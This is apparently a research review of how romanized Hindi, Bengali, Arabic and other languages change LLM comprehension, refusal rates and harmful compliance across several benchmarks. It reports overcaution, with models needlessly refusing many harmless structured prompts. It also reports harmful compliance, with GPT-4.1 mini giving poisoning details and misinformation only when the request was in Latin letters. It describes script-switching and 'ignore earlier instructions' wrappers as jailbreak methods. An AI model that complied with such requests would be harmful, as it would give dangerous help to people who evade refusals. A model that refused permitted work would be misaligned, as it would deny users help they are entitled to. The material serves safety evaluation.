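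The table doesn't show how many of those errors romanization caused, because a model also mislabels some native-script messages that it understands. The researchers therefore returned to HealthBench and kept only the 1,527 pairs in which Qwen had understood both versions. Its weighted F1 was 74.8 in native script, almost the same as in English, and 70.9 in romanized text. The difference was 2 points in Hindi, 9 in Marathi and 11 in Kannada. In Punjabi, Qwen did slightly better on the romanized versions.

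So a model can restate a romanized message correctly and still use it less well. Partial misreadings may partly explain the remaining gap, since GPT-5.1 had instructions to overlook missing noncritical details. Either way, understanding is a matter of degree. If deciding whether to refuse resembles deciding whether a message is an emergency, a model might roughly understand a romanized request and still fail to treat it as harmful.

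Another experiment had a similar result. When GPT-4o first converted the real romanized messages into native script, its own weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3 80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. GPT-4o could evidently read the romanized messages well enough to convert them, but it classified them better in native script.

Research on models' internals suggests how this could happen. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal units that respond mainly to one language. Hindi sentences in Devanagari and the same sentences in Latin letters activated largely different sets of these units, and the romanized set barely overlapped with the English one. The pattern persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although these larger models translated romanized text fairly well. A model may therefore understand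 a romanized sentence but process it differently from the same sentence in its native script. Verma and colleagues suggest that this could explain some changes in safety behaviour, but they did not test refusals.

### Bengali, Arabic and Sinhala

Khullar and colleagues did not test Bengali. Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) partly fill that gap in *5-Dialects-BN* with 6,000 sentences from five regional dialects, each written in both Bengali script and Latin letters. They asked seven models to translate a sample into English and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, from 0 to 100.

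| Model | BLEU, Bengali script | BLEU, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 26.9 |

The sentences are the same in both columns, so differences in content cannot explain the drop. The paper concludes that romanized input is consistently worse, but its BLEU scores are mixed. When told to reason step by step before translating, five of the seven models scored higher on the romanized sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 32.5 on romanized text and 25.4 on Bengali script. Two other translation measures still favoured Bengali script, so the reversal may partly reflect BLEU's sensitivity to exact wording.

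The evidence for Arabic is more limited. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) tested models on 100 Tunisian sentences in Arabic and Latin script and found that the models did far worse on these than on Standard Arabic or English. That comparison changes the dialect as well as the script, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from Latin letters.

Larger models do not necessarily understand romanized text better. In *Script Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark for Sinhala, models performed far worse on romanized text, and parameter count had almost no correlation with performance. Only two of the five best models in Sinhala script were also among the five best in Latin script.

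### Why irregular spelling is hard to read

The romanized Hindi question about the eighth month of pregnancy reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer spells the word for "what" both *kya* and *ky*, shortens *nahi* ("not") to *ni*, and leaves the first vowel out of *karna* ("to do"). A Hindi speaker would have little trouble reading this, but it can cause several problems for a language model.

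The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, probably keeps *month* whole but may cut *krna* into fragments that also occur in unrelated English words. The model then has to recognise the Hindi word from an unusual combination of fragments.

A model can learn what a combination of tokens means if that combination is common in its training data, but each additional spelling divides the examples. If a word occurs 10,000 times in native script, its token sequence is the same each time. If it occurs 10,000 times in Latin letters with twenty spellings, the rarer spellings might appear only a few dozen times each. Keleg and colleagues give four spellings of the Arabic for "my love": *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi*.

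Some romanized words also look like English ones. The Hindi for "were" is usually typed *the*, and the Hindi for "I" is often typed *main*. *Indi-RomCoM* contains a mixed sentence that uses *the* once as the English article and once as the Hindi verb. The model has to work out from context which language each word belongs to, and the surrounding words may be irregular too.

Latin spelling can also lose information. Arabic has separate letters for two *t* sounds, and both usually become *t*. The romanization Jawad and colleagues used for Bengali merges some long and short vowels and some aspirated and unaspirated consonants. When they converted the romanized sentences back with a fixed letter table, 14% to 21% of the characters came out wrong, and the models did no better on the result than on the romanized text. GPT-4o's conversions of the health messages did help, probably because a language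 model can use context to choose between possible words. Human readers rely on context too, and several people in Keleg and colleagues' survey said they find Arabizi hard to read when the writer speaks another dialect.

### Why the number of tokens is not the cause

Romanized text in Indian languages usually breaks into fewer tokens than the same text in its native script, so excess tokens are usually not what makes it hard for models. *RomanSetu* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) counted how many tokens the open model Llama 2 needed per word.

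| Language | Native script | Latin letters, informal style | Latin letters, rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.36 | 2.98 | 3.98 |
| Marathi | 8.91 | 3.64 | 4.84 |
| Gujarati | 18.44 | 3.39 | 4.16 |
| Tamil | 12.11 | 4.89 | 5.35 |
| Malayalam | 12.85 | 5.04 | 5.56 |

With Llama 2's tokenizer, Hindi took about two and a half times as many tokens in Devanagari as in informal Latin spelling, and Gujarati took more than five times as many in its own script. That tokenizer handled Indian scripts unusually poorly, but Jawad and colleagues also found that romanized Bengali generally took fewer tokens than Bengali script in newer models. If token count alone determined comprehension, models would understand romanized text better than native script.

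How a word splits into tokens may still matter. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their dialect sentences and compared individual translations. Translation quality fell most on sentences where romanization had increased the number of tokens by more than usual. The researchers interpret unusual splitting as a sign of a damaged or ambiguous spelling, not as evidence that romanized text is too long.

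Husain and colleagues also showed that a model can learn romanized text well. They trained one copy of Llama 2 further on about 500 million words per language in native script and another on the same text in Latin letters, then fine-tuned both to follow instructions. The romanized copy translated from English better than the native-script copy, scoring 46.9 against 37.4 on a measure of character overlap. The two were about equal at translating into English (50.8 against 49.8), and the romanized copy was worse at judging sentiment (82.4 against 88.9).

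*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) found something similar with encoder models, which analyse text but do not write it. Models trained entirely on romanized text performed only 0.5% or 1.3% worse on average than models trained on the native script, depending on the romanization tool.

In both studies, a program produced the romanized text, so the spelling was probably far more regular than what people type. The results rule out the simple view that Latin letters are inherently hard for a model. They are compatible with a narrower view, that models have seen too little romanized text, in too many spellings, to read it reliably. If this is right, comprehension should improve as developers train on more romanized text.

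### Whether poor writing makes a harmful answer useless

A model that understands a romanized request may still write a poor romanized answer. Sharma and colleagues studied this in newer models than most of the reading tests used. They told four models to rewrite 142 English question-and-answer pairs in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, using no native script. The table shows how many answers out of 142 had each of the two main failures.

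| Model | Failure | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Native or other non-Latin script | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Native or other non-Latin script | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Native or other non-Latin script | 8 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | English copied unchanged | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Gemini sometimes wrote whole paragraphs in Telugu script, and it once put a Russian word into a Telugu answer. Thirteen times, Qwen repeated a word or phrase until it reached its length limit. Native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.7 out of 12, Claude 9.3, Gemini 8.9 and Qwen 4.5. Qwen averaged 8.3 in Hindi but only 2.9 in Kannada, which makes many of its Kannada answers close to useless. The researchers deliberately picked many problem cases for these ratings, so the averages do not describe typical answers.

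For harmful requests, such failures reduce the danger only if they make the answer unusable, as a loop of repeated words does. Instructions in Telugu script or English are just as usable for someone who can read them. Native speakers also marked answers down for sounding too formal or like translated English, which would hardly matter to someone who wanted dangerous information. Mistakes in a quantity or a key term would matter more, but the study did not test harmful answers or count such mistakes.

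A model also doesn't need to write romanized Hindi to answer a request in it. *Indi-RomCoM* gave models romanized text mixed with English and told them to reply in the same language and script. Llama 3.1 8B replied mainly in English more than 99% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 36% of the time. A model's inability to write romanized text well is therefore weak protection against harmful answers, especially in Hindi, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none of the failures in the table.

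### Toxicity detection in mixed instructions

*Indi-RomCoM* seems to link comprehension and safety more directly, because one of its seven tasks is deciding whether a text is toxic. It covers Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, with 100 examples per task and three levels of mixing with English. The paper attributes the low scores on the toxicity task to English-centred safety data, but a supporter of the comprehension view could argue that the models failed to understand the insults.

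The result is weak evidence for either interpretation. According to an appendix, the researchers mixed languages only in the labels and explanations around the toxic text, never in the text itself. But an example elsewhere in the paper contains an insult in romanized Hindi with one English word, so it is unclear what the models had to read. If the appendix is right, the task measures how models handle mixed-language instructions, and the low scores do not show that they miss toxicity in romanized text.

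The general drop in accuracy on mixed text fits the comprehension view better, but those figures have problems too. Mistral 3B lost 17.5 points at the highest level of mixing, while two Qwen3 models did slightly better than in English. Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B have the same average scores, to the decimal, in every condition, which suggests an error in the data. There is also no native-script condition, so the drop could come from the Indian language, the mixing or the Latin spelling.

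### How refusals could fall without more harm

The comprehension view makes a prediction that researchers can test. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests that a model understands, and *h* the share of those understood requests to which it gives real help. Suppose that it refuses all the other requests it understands and gives a useless reply to anything it doesn't. Then:

refusal rate = u × (1 − h)

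harmful compliance rate = u × h

Suppose a model understands 95% of harmful requests in native script and 55% in Latin letters. In either script, it helps with 2% of the requests it understands and refuses the rest. Switching from native script to Latin letters lowers its refusal rate from about 93% to 54%, but also lowers its harmful compliance rate from 1.9% to 1.1%. Refusals fall because the model more often misinterprets the request, translates it without answering, or asks for clarification.

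If poor comprehension is the whole explanation, romanized text should cause more misunderstandings, while harmful compliance stays level or falls. Refusals should also drop more in languages that models read badly, such as Kannada and Telugu, than in Hindi. A rise in harmful compliance would mean that the model had become more willing to help with requests it understood. In Al Ghanim and colleagues' Arabic test, GPT-4 misunderstood far more requests in Latin letters, as expected, but it also gave more unsafe answers, which poor comprehension alone does not predict.

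Partial comprehension could explain such a rise. A model might recognise that a question is about a medicine but miss the words that reveal a plan to hurt someone. It might then answer the question as if it were innocent, giving information that could still be useful to the person asking. To distinguish this from a gap in safety training, a researcher would have to check whether the model had understood each request's harmful purpose as well as its topic.

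## The view that Latin script adds little risk or even lowers it

Some test results suggest that Latin script adds little or no risk. In a few experiments, models were no easier to manipulate in romanized text than in native script, and in one large experiment they were harder. Supporters of this view can also argue that the larger gap is between English and other languages, in either script.

The comprehension explanation makes this view plausible. Some models also barely change between scripts. In *BanglaShield*, judges considered 80.1% of Gemma 4 31B's responses appropriate in Bengali script and 76.9% in Latin letters. But the two benchmarks that seem to support the view most directly do not measure harmful help.

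### Lower jailbreak success in 12 South Asian languages

In *IndicJR* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models included GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Sarvam 1, which specialises in Indian languages. For 42,636 of the prompts, answers required a fixed structure with a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a justification. The other 2,580 prompts allowed free-form answers.

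Most of the prompts contain no harmful request. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took harmless text from Wikipedia and wrapped it in manipulative instructions, for example to ignore earlier instructions, play a role or use a different output format. In the structured track, an attack counts as successful if the model chooses "comply" or its answer leaks forbidden content.

To test the effect of script, they used a transliteration program to make a romanized version of these prompts and a mixed version with both romanized and native-script lines. The table shows the success rates in the structured track, averaged over the 12 models.

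| Language | Native script | Romanized | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.750 | 0.394 | 0.505 |
| Bengali | 0.767 | 0.410 | 0.566 |
| Urdu | 0.800 | 0.369 | 0.364 |
| Tamil | 0.679 | 0.448 | 0.575 |
| All 12 languages | 0.755 | 0.416 | 0.488 |

Romanization lowered the success rate in every language, most in Urdu and least in Tamil. The drop varied more between models than between languages. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell by 64 points and GPT-4o's by 9, while the rates for Qwen 1.5 7B and Sarvam 1 hardly changed. The paper says the drops occurred in models with open weights, but the rates for Command-A and Grok-3, which it lists as API models, fell by 59 and 44 points.

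### Why the drop does not show that romanized text is safer

In this comparison, an answer can count as a successful jailbreak without giving any harmful help. One of the paper's examples is a pair of Odia sentences about how a door protects a house, with an instruction to answer in a particular format. The model's answer counts as a success even though it chose "comply", ignored the format and gave an irrelevant justification about geography and population.

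Refusals in this track also don't clearly indicate caution. When the structured prompts contained harmless text and no manipulation, GPT-4o refused 65% of them and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. Neither model refused any harmless prompts in the free-form track. Asking for a formal decision therefore seems to cause many of the refusals, and a lower success rate in Latin letters could mean that the models refused more harmless tasks.

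Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's own reading of 100 answers to manipulated prompts supports this. They found no unsafe content, and the main fault was needless refusal. Some refusals wrongly stated that the user had supplied no text, which seems more like a failure to process the prompt than a safety measure.

Garbled answers can also make a model look safer, because under the paper's rules an answer that does not fit the required structure counts as an abstention. Suppose that a model complies with 75 of 100 native-script prompts and refuses 25. When the same prompts are in Latin script, it complies with 42, refuses 25 and gives garbled answers to 33. The prompts' success rate falls from 75% to 42%, even though the number of refusals stays the same.

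The published figures do not quite fit that rule, though. Only 19% of Sarvam 1's answers to manipulated prompts had a valid structure, yet its success rate is 96%. If the rate covered all prompts and garbled answers counted as abstentions, it could not be near that high. Five other models also have success rates above their share of valid answers.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri may have left abstentions out of the total, in which case confused answers would not lower the success rate. The script comparison gives only success rates, so readers cannot tell how often the models failed to read the romanized prompts.

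In the free-form track, success rates ranged from 93% to 100%. Any answer to a manipulated prompt counts as a success in this track if it contains no refusal phrase, and the underlying tasks are harmless, so most of these "jailbreaks" are probably models doing an acceptable task. The rates are also so high that romanization could hardly increase them.

The benchmark's free-form track includes only five directly harmful requests per language. Models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of them, but the sample is too small for a useful comparison of scripts. The paper's introduction also describes, without giving counts, a request about explosives that several models answered unsafely in Odia script and often refused in Latin letters.

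Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop to tokenization and the structured answer format, not to script itself, and they do not claim that romanization makes models safe. They also warn that their standardized transliteration may not capture the irregular spelling of real users. Their evidence for the role of tokenization is limited, since the correlations they report are only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

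### Identical scores in standard and romanized Bengali

Hassan and Hossain appear to have found no effect in one widely used model. They tested several models on Bengali prompts with and without their guard model, BanglaVeilGuard. The table shows the results without it.

| Model | Attack success, standard Bengali | Attack success, romanized | Harmless requests refused, standard Bengali | Harmless requests refused, romanized |
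|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| BanglaLLama 3B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TituLLM 3B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TigerLLM 1B | 87.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 56.2% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Claude's identical scores are weak evidence about the effect of script. The success rate was already 93.8% in standard Bengali and could rise by only about 6 points, so the test could not have detected a large increase in risk. BanglaLLama and TituLLM were already at 100%, so their rates could not rise at all.

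The samples are also small. The paper lists 41 unsafe prompts in each of these two forms, but Claude's 93.8% and its confidence interval of 71.7% to 98.9% fit 15 successes out of 16. The other attack success rates for unguarded models are also multiples of one-sixteenth. If Hassan and Hossain used 16 prompts per form, one different answer would change a score by about 6 points.

The 93.8% is not believable as a rate of harmful help. The scoring program only searched for refusal phrases. Claude's replies often reached the 128-token limit, about a paragraph, and Hassan and Hossain acknowledge that this may have cut off refusals. Some of the "unsafe" prompts are also harmless. One only asks what defences the model has against attempts to extract its hidden instructions, so an ordinary answer would count as a successful attack.

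Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost no unsafe replies in the test of dialectal Arabic described earlier. That test used different prompts and a different language, but a newer Claude model is still unlikely to give real help with nearly every harmful request in Bengali.

TigerLLM 9B is the only model in the table that looks safer in Latin letters. Its attack success fell from 9 of 16 prompts to 6, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 of 15 to 9. It therefore seems to refuse more requests in general rather than recognise harm better.

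### The argument that language matters more than script

The argument about language is that models lose most of their reliability when a user leaves English, and that switching to Latin letters afterwards changes little. This argument does not depend on either benchmark. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found the same pattern in a different task. Three open models answered questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish about a passage they were given, and Singh measured how often the answers were faithful to it.

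| Model | Faithful answers, English | Faithful answers, Hindi | Faithful answers, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models did far worse in Hindi than in English, and about as badly in Hinglish as in Hindi. Singh also trained simple classifiers to detect unfaithful answers from the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on Hindi worked better on Hinglish than classifiers trained on English did. If refusals followed the same pattern, a safety test in Hindi would reveal most of the problem.

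But Singh made the Hinglish text by taking Hindi in Devanagari and replacing some of its nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. The comparison therefore shows the effect of mixing languages, not of typing Hindi words in Latin letters.

Even the drop from English to Hindi may be exaggerated. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question could fail. That might help explain Mistral's score of under 1%. Nearly half the Hindi questions also came from a collection with no English counterpart in the study.

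Two other studies use Hinglish in Latin letters, but neither measures refusals. In *KiranaBench* (2026), language models run a simulated neighbourhood shop and write emails to suppliers. The three models it ranks were much worse at writing emails the supplier could read when the supplier used Hindi or Hinglish rather than English.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* measured how strongly six older or smaller open models preferred stereotyped sentence completions. It found statistically significant differences between English and each Indian-language version, but none between Hinglish and Hindi. The paper concludes that English had the least bias, but its averages do not support that, since Hinglish scored 1.30, English 1.40 and Hindi 1.41. Differences this small are weak evidence that either language or script matters much.

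### Refusals in English, native script and Latin letters

Script affects refusals in Arabic and Hindi much more than the argument about language implies. *Recoverable but Unused* used the same 200 harmful requests in every written form, so it can separate the effect of script from that of language. These are the average refusal rates of the ten open models it tested.

| Language | English version | Native script | Latin letters |
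|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98.0% | 93.2% | 25.4% |
| Hindi | 98.0% | 92.5% | 31.8% |

Switching from English to the native script lowered refusals by about 5 points, and switching from there to Latin letters lowered them by another 61 to 68 points. The Hindi comparison used rule-based transliteration, so the drop may be a different size when people type romanized Hindi themselves.

In the web-page test by Nawal and colleagues, switching to Latin letters also affected the commercial models far more than switching from English to Devanagari did.

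Other evidence suggests that the gap between English and Hindi or Bengali can be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured refusals of harmful prompts under several cues about whether the model was being tested. The rates below are for the cue indicating ordinary deployment.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 93.0% |
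| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 63.8% |

Gemma refused more often in all three Indian languages than in English, while Qwen refused less often. Gemma's high rate in Kannada does not necessarily mean that it detected more harm, because a model may also refuse more harmless requests in some languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), another benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

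Language seems to matter more when a model has had little training text in it. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated harmful requests into 17 languages and counted an attack as successful if a classifier did not label the reply a refusal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on average in English and four other high-resource languages, but 97% of the time in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Both languages normally use Latin letters, so romanization cannot be the cause.

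Hindi, by contrast, had a success rate of 15% in Devanagari, not far above the high-resource average, and 99% in Latin letters. *Recoverable but Unused* found nearly the same result with the same model, which refused 90% of Hindi requests in Devanagari and 9% in transliteration. Neither result measures how many of the replies were harmful.

Ifebi and colleagues also report a reversal with Qwen2.5 7B, in which harmful requests succeeded 48 percentage points less often in romanized Russian than in English. This does not show that romanization lowers risk, because the comparison is with English rather than with Russian in Cyrillic. For a gap this large, the model must also have failed to refuse at least 48% of the English requests, yet in *Recoverable but Unused* it refused 99% of English requests from the same collection, AdvBench. The reversal may therefore come from an unusual baseline or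 different scoring.

### A narrower claim about harmful answers

No good evidence supports the claim that romanization makes models safer, and the claim that language matters more than script is wrong for refusals in Arabic and Hindi in the models tested. But romanization could still add little to the harmful help that models give.

*Recoverable but Unused* is the best evidence for this narrower claim. A second model judged whether replies contained specific, usable harmful content. No model produced such content in more than 4.5% of replies to requests in Arabizi or transliterated Hindi, or in more than 5.0% of replies to requests in the ordinary written forms. So refusals fell by 60 percentage points or more on average without a comparable rise in harmful answers. The models tested were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, and the main test cut replies off after 96 tokens. The result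 may not hold for larger models that read romanized text better.

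## Whether romanization brings more harmful answers or only fewer refusals

Many models refuse fewer harmful requests when the requests are written in Latin letters, and the three views differ on what the models do instead of refusing. The coverage explanation predicts that they give more harmful answers, the comprehension explanation predicts that they misunderstand more requests, and the third view predicts little change in harm.

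The most detailed paired test that scores harmful help separately from refusal is in Bengali.

### Six models and 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bengali

*BanglaShield* draws its prompts from six existing datasets and sorts them into four levels by applying fixed rules to the labels they already had.

| Level | Meaning | Test prompts | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No harmful request, mostly customer complaints | 698 | Not part of the reply test |
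| Offensive | Insulting or discriminatory language, but no request for harmful help | 314 | A useful answer |
| Harmful | Request for low- or medium-risk harmful help | 538 | Refusal or safe redirection |
| Severe | Request for high-risk harmful help | 499 | Refusal or safe redirection |

A translation model rewrote each of the 2,049 prompts in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

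The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Maverick, Command A+ and TigerLLM 9B, which specialises in Bengali. Each model first labelled every prompt in every form with one of the four levels, then replied to the 1,351 prompts above the Safe level, for a total of 24,318 replies across the models.

Two LLM judges scored each reply, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed 81.9% of the time on whether a reply was appropriate for the prompt's level.

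### Unsafe prompts that the models called safe

The models missed many unsafe prompts in Bengali script and more in Latin letters. The table shows the share of Offensive, Harmful and Severe prompts that each model labelled Safe.

| Model | Bengali script | Code-mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
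| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |

The models rarely called safe prompts unsafe. In Bengali script, they did so for under 1% of safe prompts, but they called 34.1% of Severe prompts safe. They labelled only 12.3% of Severe prompts as Severe, and romanization halved that share.

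Command A+ labelled 91.7% of the romanized prompts Safe, although only 34.1% were. This may be because it failed to interpret the prompts correctly.

These labels are also of little use as a safeguard. A simulated filter that blocked any request the model itself had labelled Harmful or Severe lowered harmful compliance by only about 5 percentage points in each form. The models had labelled most of the requests they complied with as Safe or merely Offensive, so the filter let those through.

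### Two opposite changes behind one average

The share of appropriate replies averaged 78.3% in Bengali script, 77.0% in code-mixed text and 68.0% in Latin letters. However, this measure counts as failures both real help with a Severe request and a useless answer to an Offensive prompt, which is insulting but harmless. Offensive prompts account for about a third of the drop in Latin letters.

The paper's harmful compliance rate is the share of the 1,037 Harmful and Severe requests that the model complied with, according to the judges. It excludes the Offensive prompts. The average rate changed little, from 35.8% in Bengali script to 34.0% in Latin letters. But the rate rose for some models and fell for others, so the average alone doesn't show that script adds no risk.

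| Model | Harmful compliance, Bengali script | Harmful compliance, Latin letters | Appropriate replies to Offensive prompts, Bengali script | Appropriate replies to Offensive prompts, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
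| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 all complied more often in Latin letters, and their average compliance rate rose from about 35.8% to 41.1%. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often, and their average fell from about 35.9% to 19.9%, which cancelled out the rise in the other four.

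When Offensive prompts were written in Latin letters, the rate of appropriate replies fell by more than 40 points for Command A+ and TigerLLM, and changed by less than 4 for the other four models. Needless refusals also count as inappropriate, but the two models had probably not become more cautious. Command A+ in particular is unlikely to have refused out of caution, because it classified 88% of the unsafe romanized prompts as safe.

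Its replies to Harmful and Severe requests also fit the explanation that the model often misread the request. When these requests were in Latin letters, about 31% of the replies were inappropriate, but the judges counted only 18% as compliance, so at least 13% were inappropriate without complying.

A rough calculation suggests that even these two models became more willing to help with requests they understood. Suppose that appropriate replies to Offensive prompts rise and fall with understanding. If only understanding had changed, harmful compliance would have fallen in the same proportion, and Command A+'s rate in Latin letters would have been:

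32.0% × (25.2 / 71.0) = 11.4%

The actual figure was 17.8%. For TigerLLM, the same calculation gives 17.2%, while the actual figure was 21.9%. Offensive prompts may be easier or harder to understand than Harmful ones, so this is only weak evidence that the coverage explanation also applies to models that understand the prompts poorly.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar split when they compared languages, measuring harmful answers after a model had opened a web page. When requests were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole instead of English, the average rate of harmful answers across ten models rose by only 2.4 percentage points. The rate rose by 14.2 points in the four commercial models but fell by 11.6 in the four smallest open ones. The small models refused about as often as in English (an estimated 24% of answers, compared with 26%), but their unusable answers rose from 8% to 22%.

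### Requests that GPT-4.1 mini answered only in Latin letters

GPT-4.1 mini had the largest rise in compliance. For example, it refused to answer a question about poisoning an animal in Bengali script and in the code-mixed version, but when the question was in Latin letters, it gave a specific quantity and offered more detail. It also refused a request for political misinformation in Bengali script but complied when the request was in Latin letters.

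These cases show that some of the extra compliance was real help from a model that had understood the request. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such replies are.

The researchers also found models answering a different question entirely, and they suspect that ambiguous Latin spelling is to blame.

### How far to trust the compliance figures

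The compliance rates in *BanglaShield* are almost certainly higher than the share of replies that gave real help. In Bengali script, the judges rated about 22% of replies to Harmful and Severe requests as inappropriate but 35.8% as compliant, so at least about 14% were rated both compliant and appropriate. A reply that redirects the user to safe information could count as both.

The judges also interpreted "complied" differently. The first two gave the same yes-or-no answer on compliance for only 48.2% of replies, and agreed far more often on whether a reply was appropriate. Any disagreement sent a reply to the third judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made the final decision on 70.6% of replies. On a separate scale for the amount of help, only 5% to 22% of replies to Harmful and Severe requests gave material or direct assistance.

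Some of the labels are doubtful too. More than half of the Harmful prompts come from the XSafety dataset, and under the labeling rules, every prompt in its mental-health category is Harmful. A supportive answer to someone who is struggling could therefore count as harmful compliance. Hassan and Hossain, whose benchmark also draws on XSafety, treat requests for mental-health support as deserving a careful, helpful reply.

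These problems affect the level of the rates more than the comparison between scripts, because the prompts and judges were the same for both. The rise also appears in the share of appropriate replies, a measure on which the judges agreed better. For the four models that complied more, that share fell on average from 80% to 68% on Severe requests. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest drop, from 68.3% to 51.9%. Some of the added failures could be misreadings, but these models answered Offensive prompts about as well as before, so a general loss of comprehension is unlikely to explain most of them.

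The rises in compliance of 3 points for Gemma 4 and 4 points for Llama 4 Maverick may be partly due to chance. With 1,037 requests per script, two independent samples could easily differ by about 4 points. The margin is probably narrower here because the requests were the same in both scripts. The rises for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are larger.

The effect of script also depended on the source of the prompts. For prompts from MultiJail, a multilingual jailbreak collection, the share of appropriate replies fell from 83.3% in Bengali script to 64.0% in Latin script. For prompts based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, it hardly changed (53.9% and 53.1%). The models already handled these local harms badly in Bengali script, so a test that uses only translated prompts may overstate how much safety a user loses by switching to Latin script. However, there were only 108 local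 prompts.

The unchecked romanized prompts may contain errors that no Bengali speaker would make. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and none was among the strongest available when the researchers ran the test in October 2026.

### Why code-mixing changed so little

The code-mixed prompts in *BanglaShield* are mostly in Bengali script. A program inserted English words in Latin letters, Hindi words in Devanagari and Urdu words in Arabic script, so each word kept its usual spelling. Romanization, by contrast, gives every Bengali word a spelling the model may rarely have seen.

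This probably explains why code-mixing had so little effect. Harmful compliance averaged 36.6% in code-mixed text, less than a percentage point above the rate in Bengali script. Classification worsened only slightly, and by a similar amount for all three inserted languages. It did not worsen steadily as the program replaced more words, although the share of words replaced varied little, mostly between a third and a half.

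The models handled the mixed sentences even though many were ungrammatical. In one customer complaint, the program replaced the Bengali word for "help" with the English word "for". A classifier that the researchers trained only on Bengali script also handled code-mixed prompts far better than romanized ones.

Code-mixing can still change the result for a single prompt. All six models classified a request about concealing a death as unsafe when it was written in Bengali script, but five labelled the code-mixed version Safe.

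The small average effect does not hold for everyday Banglish, in which the Bengali words are also written in Latin letters. Hassan and Hossain tested both kinds of mixing on TigerLLM 9B. The model refused 2 of 15 harmless prompts in Bengali script with English nouns and 10 of 15 in Banglish. Both counts were almost the same without the English words. In these tiny samples, the script affected refusals much more than the English words did.

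Banerjee and colleagues found much larger effects of mixing, but their comparison was with English.

### What replaced the refusals in Arabic and Hindi

The closest equivalent for Arabic and Hindi is *Recoverable but Unused*, in which a judge sorted replies from ten open models into four groups but did not consider whether the replies were harmful.

| Written form | Refusal | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
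|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |

Coherent but off-topic replies replaced almost all the lost refusals. On-topic replies did not increase in Arabizi and rose by only 3 points in romanized Hindi. Most of these models therefore behaved as Command A+ and TigerLLM did in Bengali.

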